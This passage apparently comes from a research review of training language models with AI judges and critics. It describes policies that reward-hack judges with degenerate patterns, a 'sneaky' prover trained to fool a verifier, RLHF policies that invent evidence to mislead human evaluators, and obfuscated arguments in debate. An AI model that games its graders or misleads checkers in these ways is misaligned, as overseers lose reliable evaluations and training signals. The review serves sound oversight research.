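The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues had first let the policy try each problem eight times, classing problems it solved once or twice as hard and those it solved five to seven times as easy. They then compared twelve pairs of runs, with the two runs in each pair differing only in whether they used the hard or easy set. The policy exploited the judge on the hard set in seven pairs and on the easy set in none.

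The pass-rate rule gives one reason, which is that hard problems leave few good answers to compete with the bad ones. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), adds another. It samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by how much the rewards vary. In a group of eight where a fraction q of the answers pass, each passing answer gets a weight of:

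√(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

A passing answer gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight in its group to pass, but only about 0.35 if seven pass. When the judge accepts a worthless answer to a hard problem, that answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so it has a large effect on the policy. On average, accepted worthless answers had about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

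#### Accurate judges with serious weaknesses

A judge that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier is a general model fine-tuned to check mathematical answers. The fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%. But the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the degenerate patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary answers seldom contain these patterns, so a test on ordinary answers can't reveal the difference.

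The smallest judge in the study had only half a billion parameters, but its developers had trained it specifically for this kind of checking. It accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. Wang acknowledges that the link between a judge's ability and its resistance may therefore hold only for general-purpose models with no special training as judges.

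#### The patterns had to be planted

The main weakness of the exposure study is that the policy hardly ever wrote the patterns on its own, with only 19 of its first 174,760 answers containing one. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on data that included examples of the patterns. These examples made up about a quarter of the training set in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in six later ones. In three control runs without planted patterns, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The study is good evidence about which weakness a policy exploits first once it has started writing several of the patterns, but it doesn't show how often a policy starts writing them.

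Three hundred steps is also a short run. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the policy's fake refusals took 700 to 1,000 steps to succeed, so a run that looks safe early on may not stay safe. And a larger policy could produce flaws that nobody has listed.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses in the judge instead of the policy. Their judge graded answers against a rubric and gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never did in the other two, and the researchers suspect the feature was too rare in its answers.

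They also found that exploitation began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers. Training makes good answers more common, along with whatever usually accompanies them. Egashira and colleagues saw the reverse when rare passwords that mostly came with wrong answers disappeared. A blind spot may therefore be most dangerous when the flaw tends to appear in good work, since even correct labels then help to spread it. Training with a biased judge could also leave a policy worse than before training. On a medical test, a policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with an unbiased judge, and 36.1 after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise.

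### Rewards from written criteria and criticisms

A rubric is like a list of criticisms that someone wrote before seeing the answer, so training with rubrics comes closer to training with a critic. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose rubric-trained model gave more complete but less accurate answers, also measured how often the grader wrongly marked a criterion as met. They compared a weak grader with a strong one, using a panel of three leading models as the reference.

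At each stage of training, the researchers took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. With the weak grader, the share of these false successes on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended. The stronger grader clearly helped here, although reference models can all make the same mistake, as the fake refusals showed.

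The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made nearly the same kinds. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something on the same general topic. A critic might similarly fail to object when an answer only roughly does what the user asked. If so, a stronger critic could make the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker one, but less often.

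The experiment by Kenton and colleagues is the closest to the arrangement that DaemonicSigil criticised, because a critic's written comments affect the reward. In the baseline, which had no critic, the judge read the policy's solution, and the policy earned more reward the more often the judge accepted it over eight attempts. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined. The policy learned to insert text that imitated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. Writing out its evaluation each time didn't protect the judge, and its evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

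Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong before the judge decided. In preliminary runs, they used existing models as critics and kept them fixed while the policy trained. They report that these runs did about as well as runs without a critic, or worse, but give few details, so this is weak evidence about fixed critics in general. Training the critic together with the policy worked better. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, and stayed near its peak for much longer.

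## Does retraining the critic alongside the model solve the problem?

Kenton and colleagues got better results by training the critic together with the policy, which suggests a possible fix for the leak. Labels reveal the weaknesses of only the critic that helped produce them, so if developers keep retraining the critic on the policy's newest answers, what the policy has learned about the critic soon goes out of date.

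In the worked example, type C programs, which hide errors, grow from 1% of the policy's output to 25% after one round of training. If the developer then retrains the critic so that it passes 5% of type C programs instead of 90%, good programs make up 40% of the output after the second round and 93% after the third, compared with 12% when the critic never changes.

Selection also makes the blind spot easier to find. In the first batch, only one program in a hundred is type C. In the second, about 80% of the programs that pass the old critic are type C, so a person who checks five of them will almost certainly see one. But the person has to recognise that the program is hiding an error. Retraining the critic on its own verdicts would only teach it that type C programs are good.

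### Patching one hole at a time

DaemonicSigil's whack-a-mole objection applies here, because a critic that learns to catch one flaw may still miss the next. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the general problem. If developers penalise one bad behaviour, the system's next-best option may be a very similar behaviour that the penalty doesn't cover. The essay's example is a series of attempted fixes to an AI whose goal is to produce human happiness.

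The same can happen with a policy that has no goal of its own. Suppose the critic learns to flag programs that catch an error and ignore it. The policy still writes many similar programs, and a few might record the error in a file that nobody reads. If the retrained critic passes those, training makes them more common.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a reply on LessWrong, considers whether a system could learn to write semi-general patches instead of single fixes. For a critic, this would mean learning from type C programs the rule that a program must report its failures. That rule also excludes the unread file. A critic that had only memorised what type C programs look like would need a new correction for each variant.

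Retraining the critic can still fail if the critic misses another type of flaw that started out much more common than good programs. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the first programs is type D, which hides errors so subtly that even the retrained critic passes 90% of these programs. After three rounds, type D has grown from 0.01% of the output to about 6%, and 87% of the programs are good. Retraining the critic on type C helped both type D and good programs, because type C had been competing with both. Good programs stay ahead because they started out ten times as common as type D. If type D had instead started out ten times as common as good programs, as type C did, most of the output would still be flawed.

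Retraining the critic works if the flawed answers it still accepts are rare compared with good ones, and if its mistakes are corrected faster than the model produces new flaws that it misses. The speed of correction depends on where the corrections come from. Experiments have used experts, automatic checks and answer keys.

### How long a correction lasts

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) asked whether repeated retraining resolves over-optimisation, postpones it or makes it recur in new forms. A reward model learns from answers by an earlier policy, then has to score answers unlike any it has seen. Retraining it on the latest policy's answers should reduce this mismatch.

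One study tested this over four rounds with the set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model stands in for people. Each round began by retraining a small reward model on the large one's preferences between the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. A policy (the model being taught) was then trained against the small reward model. The small reward models became harder to exploit from round to round, and the large model's scores for the policy rose. For most versions of the procedure, the gains shrank after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version.

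The best version by far trained the reward model on the preferences from every round so far, although this means each round takes more compute than the last. Keeping only the newest preferences worked less well, perhaps because training a reward model on new corrections can undo old ones.

The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but it discarded what the policy had learned. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Correcting a critic does not by itself repair a policy that has already exploited it, because the policy may no longer write many of the better answers the corrected critic would reward. The policy in this experiment had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may be quite different for a large model.

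#### Correcting a proxy with expert feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much expert effort such corrections need. They trained a model against an inexpensive proxy grader, collected an expert's written feedback on the model's latest answers, used that feedback to improve the proxy, and resumed training. They did this with Qwen3-8B writing short stories and with Claude Haiku 4.5 planning a first experiment for research proposals in AI alignment. In each case, the proxy started as the same model as the one being trained, and a stronger Claude Opus model played the expert.

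Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded answers and raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton measured the methods that needed fewer of the expert's scores against these gains. The table gives the results for stories.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Expert grades saved | Share of the full gain | How long the proxy stayed useful |
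|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | not applicable | 8% | Over-optimised within a few hundred steps |
| New written rubrics | about 50 times fewer | up to 35% | Little further gain after the first correction |
| Fine-tuning on written feedback, fewer examples | up to 20 times fewer | about 80% | Updated every 500 steps, but training became unstable in later rounds |
| Fine-tuning on written feedback, more examples | 3 times fewer | 100% | Updated every 800 steps |
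| Fine-tuning on scores alone | 3 times fewer | not stated | Over-optimised within 200 steps in every round |

The last two rows compare proxies trained on the same number of expert grades. Each update restored the scores-only proxy's agreement with the expert, but it soon collapsed again. The expert's written reasons made the corrections last longer, perhaps because they helped the proxy learn why an answer was bad.

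For research plans, fine-tuning recovered the full gain with a tenth of the expert grades. Rubrics recovered about 35% of it, no better than the 39% that Ye and Benton got from the uncorrected proxy.

When they used rubrics, the researchers had the expert grade about 100 answers after every 50 training steps, and stopped to correct the proxy once the expert's scores had clearly fallen. They did this because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. These checks and the choice between possible proxies used most of the expert grades.

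Ye and Benton also worked out when training on a proxy should help. Let R be the expert's score for an answer, and let A be the amount by which the proxy's score exceeds its average for answers to the same prompt. For a small training step of size η:

change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (R × A)

The average is positive when the proxy tends to favour the answers that the expert favours. Measuring this agreement well took about 1,000 graded answers, and the agreement fell as training went on. The formula also usually predicted an improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that faults such as incoherence or excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly, which a formula for small steps would miss.

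The best evidence that corrections last comes from a test that retrained the original Qwen3-8B policy from the start, using the finished proxies from different rounds. The proxies from the second and third rounds produced the full gain, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's answers, did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the original policy's, and the later ones did better only after several hundred steps of training. The later corrections therefore helped with a fresh policy as well as the one that had prompted them.

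Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They also used the expert, Claude Opus, to measure success, so a story that fooled it would count as an improvement. And since the expert was much stronger than the policy, the results show how to use scarce but reliable judgement more efficiently. They don't show what to do when nobody can judge the answers reliably.

### Rewarding a critic for finding errors

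Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, or *RLAC*, replaces the expert with an automatic check. It is meant for answers that have to satisfy too many requirements to check one by one, such as biographies full of facts or programs that must handle any input. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same request.
2. The critic reads each answer and names one point on which it probably fails. For a biography, this is a claim that may be false, and for a program, it is an input that may produce the wrong result.
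3. An outside validator checks only that point.
4. If the answer fails the check, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. If it passes, the policy earns 1 and the critic earns 0.

Training then makes the successful answers and successful objections more likely. In the experiments, the critic made two or four objections to each answer.

In one example, a program had to manage and resize a pixel drawing. Before training, the critic suggested testing an empty drawing, which revealed nothing. After training, it suggested enlarging a small, completely filled-in drawing. This exposed a bug in which the program returned a blank canvas instead of keeping the picture and adding empty space around it.

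The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies and measured the share of factual claims that Wikipedia supported. RLAC raised this share from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every claim during training gave 86.7% but took 5.7 times as many checks, and training against a fixed reward model gave 72.3%. The gains on code were smaller. RLAC raised one Qwen coding model's average score across several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for training on ready-made software tests and 49.1 for a fixed reward model. It raised the score of a second version of the model from 55.1 to 56.6.

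#### What happens when the critic stops learning

The researchers repeated the experiments with a fixed critic to test whether retraining mattered. On code, the share of the fixed critic's suggested inputs that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The share probably fell because the critic was missing errors, and not only because the programs had fewer errors left to find. The retrained critic's share stayed above 39%, even though the model trained with it ended up writing better programs.

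The policy solved only slightly more problems when the critic was retrained. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it solved 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the retrained one, a difference of two problems.

For biographies, a smaller Qwen model had a slightly higher share of correct claims when trained with the fixed critic (82.5%) than with the retrained critic (81.7%). It achieved this by making fewer claims, which was an easy way to avoid the fixed critic's objections. Its biographies contained about 18 correct facts on average, down from 20 before training, compared with about 22 with the retrained critic. The share of correct claims alone would not have shown this difference.

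#### Where the ground truth comes from

These results depended heavily on the validator. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the share of correct claims in the biographies fell to 60.7%, slightly below the policy's 61.9% before any training.

For biographies, the validator first confirmed that the disputed claim appeared in the sentence the critic had named, then checked the claim against Wikipedia. Without the first check, a critic rewarded for finding false claims could learn to invent them. For code, the validator ran the critic's suggested input through the policy's program and a reference program, and compared the results. The researchers generated the reference programs with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one of the two coding models they also trained, and kept only the programs that passed the existing tests. With reference programs from GPT-4o instead, the trained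 Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct had almost the same average score, 56.5 compared with 56.6.

The method therefore needed an encyclopedia for one task and a solution that was nearly always correct for the other, and neither exists for the hardest tasks. A validator needs less than a full answer key, though, because it only has to settle the one point the critic raises. The method could therefore extend to long reports whose individual claims are easy to look up. This would help less with a research plan, where the important objection may be that the experiment answers the wrong question.

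### What should a critic earn its reward for?

Xie and colleagues rewarded their code critic when its comments led a model to revise a program correctly. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critique-RL* that rewarding a critic this way can leave it poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

One study compared three rewards for training critics on mathematics problems while keeping the policy fixed. The first gave the critic 1 if the revised answer was correct. Critics trained with it became too cautious and encouraged the policy to keep its answers unchanged. The policy in this test already solved about two-thirds of the problems, so a critic that approved everything would earn a reward most of the time.

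The second reward subtracted the correctness of the original answer, to reward only improvement. It had much the same effect as the first. The original answer's correctness is fixed before the critic writes anything, so the subtraction changes the critic's score on that answer by the same amount whatever the critic writes.

The third reward gave critics 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. A critic that objected to an answer could therefore lose at most 0.2 if the answer was right but gain 1 if it was wrong. Critics trained with this reward fixed more wrong answers but did not do enough to stop the policy from making right ones wrong. Under each of the three rewards, critics got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

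This failure is serious when the critic supplies training labels. If the critic says "Check your arithmetic" about right and wrong answers alike, the comment may still help a policy that can ignore it, but it doesn't help a judge tell which answers are right.

Critique-RL separates the two skills. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 when its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns:

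correctness of the revised answer + 0.2 × correctness of the verdict − a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic

The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Qwen2.5-3B as both policy and critic. CTRL is Xie and colleagues' method.

| Critic | Correct answers after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | not applicable |
| Trained to imitate written criticisms | 44.2% | 66.5% |
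| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Critique-RL, both stages repeated | 51.0% | 86.5% |

The policy's first answers were wrong 63.1% of the time, so a critic that rejected every answer would have given the correct verdict equally often. The imitating critic and CTRL gave correct verdicts only slightly more often than that, although their comments clearly helped the policy. When Xi, Huang and colleagues removed the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage, correct verdicts fell from 82.8% to 77.7% and correct answers from 48.6% to 47.3%.

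Both stages need the correct answer to every training problem. The policy stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test whether a policy could learn to exploit the improved critic.

### Training a model to fool the verifier

Developers can train a model to look for the critic's blind spots instead of waiting for a policy to come across one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, scored how likely a solution was to be correct. A second model, the prover, wrote the solutions. It earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when instructed to be "helpful", and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when instructed to be "sneaky".

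In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all previous rounds. They then trained the prover against the new verifier. The sneaky prover found convincing mistakes, and the answer key labelled them as wrong, so the verifier could learn from them. The verifier gave only a score, without criticisms, but a developer would want the same kind of training examples for a critic.

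The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, including by kinds of attack it had not been trained on, but the sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. GPT-4 judged more of the individual steps in its solutions to be correct, and people working under a time limit caught fewer of its wrong answers. The same people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. Training against a small verifier therefore made honest solutions easier for people to check, but also produced a model that was better at misleading them.

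The helpful prover solved more problems than it had before training, but fewer than a model trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a legibility tax, because the other model's solutions were hard for people to follow. The gap narrowed in later rounds but did not close.

The helpful prover earned more for any correct solution than for any incorrect one, however convincing. The verifier's score only affected the ranking among correct solutions or among incorrect ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a misleading opponent makes a verifier more robust, but weaker evidence that the verifier's labels would be safe to train on without an answer key.

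### What a critic trained with the policy can guarantee

The case for RLAC begins with a mathematical identity. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a satisfies requirement c, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is fully correct when the smallest value of R(a, c), over every requirement c, is 1. Instead of checking every requirement, RLAC has the critic search for the one that gives the smallest value, while the policy tries to make that value as large as possible:

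max over policies, min over critics, of the average of R(a, c)

If the critic names a broken requirement whenever there is one, the best policy under this rule is also the best under a complete check of every requirement. But developers were hoping to get that ability from the training.

The pass-rate rule has a guarantee that requires less of the critic. Suppose the validator never makes a mistake, so it rejects every false objection and good answers always pass. Let d be the chance that the critic names a real flaw in a bad answer with a given kind of flaw. Such answers pass with probability 1 − d, so each round multiplies the ratio of good answers to these bad ones by 1 ÷ (1 − d). Good answers eventually make up almost all of the policy's output as long as d stays above zero for every kind of flaw, the policy writes some good answers to begin with, and no new kinds of flaw appear.

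If d is zero for some kind of flaw, the ratio never changes. Rewarding the critic for successful objections can't fix this, because the critic gets no reward for an objection it never makes. In the biography experiment, the critic made 4,800 objections per round, four to each of ten biographies per person for 120 people. If every biography contained the same flaw, training would have about five successes per round to learn from if the critic named the flaw once in a thousand attempts, but almost certainly none if it named it once in ten million. An expert can supply the missing examples only if they notice the flaw, and a sneaky prover can do so only if an answer key shows that its solution is wrong.

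Kirchner and colleagues prove a stronger result about two properties of their game. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover in the same family of models. They show that both properties hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier chooses its strategy first, taking the provers' best responses into account, and no player can gain by changing strategy. Intuitively, a sneaky prover able to write anything would find any wrong solution that the verifier accepts, so the verifier can avoid losses only by accepting no wrong solutions.

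The proof assumes that the provers can represent every possible way of assigning solutions to problems, but real language models can represent only some of them. The game also assumes that each problem has one known correct answer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that training neural networks is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently. In practice, they looked for an approximate equilibrium and tested the verifier against a limited set of attacks. Even in the ideal case, the guarantee would cover only provers from the family in the game, not a larger policy that could write solutions those provers could not.

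## Does it help if a person or a separate judge checks the criticisms?

Developers can also leave the critic unchanged and have a person or another model check each objection before it affects the label. For example, if the critic claims that a program crashes on an empty file, the checker can run the program on one and dismiss the objection if it doesn't crash.

Checking the criticisms mainly protects good answers. In the worked example, type C programs, which hide errors, win in the long run because the critic raises false objections to good programs. A checker who dismisses every false objection raises the pass rate of good programs to 100%, so good programs gain on type C instead.

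The checker can do much less about flaws that the critic doesn't mention. Let d be the chance that the critic reports a real flaw in a bad answer, v the chance that the checker accepts a true report, and u the chance that the checker finds a flaw unaided when the critic reports nothing. If the checker looks no further after dismissing a report, the bad answer passes with probability:

1 − dv − (1 − d)u

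Even if objections are checked perfectly (v = 1), the pass rate is still (1 − d)(1 − u). For type C, d is only 10%, so the pass rate is 90% with a checker who never finds a hidden error alone, and 45% with one who finds half of the errors that the critic misses. At 45%, good programs that start at 0.1% of the output would overtake type C after three rounds, compared with 22 rounds at 90%. But u is likely to be small on the tasks that most need a critic.

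A checker can also do harm by dismissing valid objections. Suppose the critic reports a certain kind of flaw in 80% of the answers that have it, and the checker accepts 70% of those reports and finds no flaws on its own. Then 44% of the flawed answers pass, compared with 20% if every report were accepted.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) shows that human judges often miss evidence nobody tells them about. The judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, with advice from people who could. When a judge had only one adviser, who might be dishonest, 52% of mistakes involved failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a two-sided debate, the opposing debater can volunteer that evidence but doesn't always do so. In 46% of the mistakes in these debates, the honest debater could have made better use of the story.

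### When training gets past human evaluators

The chance that a person finds a flaw unaided may also fall as the policy learns. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using language models that are small and old by today's standards. One policy chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The story questions had known answers, and each coding problem had 34 tests on average.

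The researchers trained the story policy against two reward models, one specific to the task and one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they first watched how people checked the code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests.

They then asked 35 people to judge answers about stories and 10 students to judge programs, without telling them which answers came from a trained policy. The evaluators worked without a critic and had three minutes for each story question and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests.

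| Task and training reward | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training. People's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the policies had hardly become more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

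People judging programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. But the programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. The policy trained on story questions also invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and misled people far less often.

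A later review of the code casts doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the training program cut the stories short. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the stories during training, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

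Fluri, Chandna and Carroll used the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose but accuracy didn't. They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer policy that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer policy but shortened the stories again, though the policy then learned little. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retest the task-specific reward model.

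The programming results have a milder version of the problem. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll think these faults could explain part of the effect but would be surprised if they explained most of it. They think the underlying risk is plausible but the reported effects are probably inflated.

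The programming figures are more useful for judging how well a person can back up a critic. If they are roughly right, the chance that an unaided evaluator catches a wrong program fell from about 70% to about 52%. The policy never trained on these people's verdicts, only on an automatic check that resembled their habits. A person who looks for the same things as the critic could therefore lose much of their value as a backup, even if their own verdicts never enter the training. The faults in the story experiment also show that a checker needs access to the evidence, because a judge without the story can't tell that a quotation is invented, however carefully it reads the argument.

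### When a judge makes good use of a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model give more accurate labels. A strong model answered 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule for transforming coloured grids. A weaker model then judged whether each answer was correct. It always saw the full problem and the answer.

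In the comparison condition, the strong model also defended its answer to the judge. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. Earlier experiments often made a model argue for an answer it would not have chosen, which weakens its arguments. In this experiment, each copy argued for the answer it chose.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising wrong ones. A judge that approves everything gets a low macro-F1, even when most answers are correct. The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer itself rather than summarising others' arguments.

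| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Verdicts with checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
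| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes could be chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler instruction to the judge, mostly because the judge did better without a critic. In the three successful pairings, the critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers the judge rejected stayed about the same. Accepting fewer wrong answers matters for training. For example, if good answers passed 90% of the time, cutting the pass rate of bad ones from 50% to 41% would multiply the ratio of good to bad answers by 2.2 each round instead of 1.8.

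#### What the judge did with an objection

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' post on the experiments, describes a program that had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The program rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, when every other node hangs directly from the root. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the minimum and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3. The judge worked out that the minimum for three nodes is 5, saw that the program would accept this impossible request, and rejected the program.

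In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, confidently replied that the code treated 0 as a special case, but the code had no such special case. The judge had received the objection but hadn't checked it against the program.

Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check two things before relying on a critic for labels. The first is whether the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The second is whether the judge's explanations show that it tests the critic's claims or accepts them without checking. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge and the judge tested its claims. Neither was true in the other two, so these five pairings can't show which matters more.

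The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings. The critic still made no difference in some of them, so this advantage wasn't enough on its own.

A judge that checks everything still depends on the critic. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the help brought the judge up to about the critic's level but not clearly above it. Most of the critic's mistakes, especially on the puzzles, were approvals of wrong answers, which checking objections can't correct. The recommended measurements also need a sample of tasks with known answers. Training changes which flaws the policy produces, so a critic that beats the judge before training may not do so later.

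#### One criticism or a longer exchange

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings. For labelling answers, they suggest a low-compute procedure in which one model answers, an independent critic checks the answer once, and the judge sees the answer and the criticism.

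They did not train a policy on these labels, and they warn that better labels don't guarantee a better or more robust policy. The closest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, who trained a policy and a critic together, using a judge's verdicts. Letting the policy answer the critic's objection before the verdict helped more when the judge was weak. A policy trained with this rebuttal and a judge that couldn't reason first became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critic but no rebuttal.

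The judge still got worse with the rebuttal. Its verdicts matched the truth less closely than the normal judge's from the start, and the match deteriorated at about the same rate. Elasky and colleagues left open the possibility that a rebuttal that changes few verdicts from untrained models could still be useful in training, where the critic learns to sway the judge and the policy needs a way to correct it.

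### An error that nobody can find

So far, the critic has had to name a flaw that the judge can check. With an obfuscated argument, the critic may know that a flaw exists but be unable to name it. This problem arises in recursive debate, where one model supports its answer with several smaller claims and the other chooses one to challenge. The first model then supports that claim with smaller ones, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to check.

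Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with an example they credit to Beth Barnes. A model claims that a certain number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. If a number isn't prime, it has a factor between 2 and its square root. The model can therefore split the numbers from 2 to the square root into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor.

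Take 10,403, which is 101 × 103. Its square root is just under 102, so the model could make ten claims:

- No number from 2 to 11 divides 10,403.
- No number from 12 to 21 divides it.
- The claims continue in the same way up to the range from 92 to 101.

Only the last claim is false, and a critic can show this by dividing 10,403 by 101.

Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test, a quick calculation, can show almost beyond doubt that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor. Both models can therefore use it to establish that one of the ten claims is false. Nobody has a practical way to find out which one, and much of modern encryption depends on that difficulty. If the critic picks a claim at random, it has a one in ten chance of picking the false one. It would then have to keep choosing correctly among ten smaller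 ranges, about 300 times in a row in all, to reach the factor. In practice, it will end up challenging a true claim, and the person who checks it will find nothing wrong.

A judge who trusts the Miller–Rabin test could settle this case without finding the factor. A long research argument usually has no such test, so the critic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Ignoring such warnings lets obfuscated arguments pass, but accepting them makes good arguments fail. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also appeared without prompting in earlier experiments with debate, so a policy might produce them without anyone intending it.

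### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

The reply that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose is to stop requiring the critic to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, gives an answer and supports it with smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for each possible answer. The prover earns more, on average, if the estimator thinks its answer likely.
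2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, then breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for those claims. If they imply a different probability for the larger question, and the prover predicted the direction of the difference, the prover earns points. If it predicted the wrong direction, it loses points.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for that claim.
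5. When the claims are small enough, a person decides whether the last one is true, and the prover's prediction earns or loses points in the same way.

The prover's reward in each round is:

weight × direction × (new result − earlier probability)

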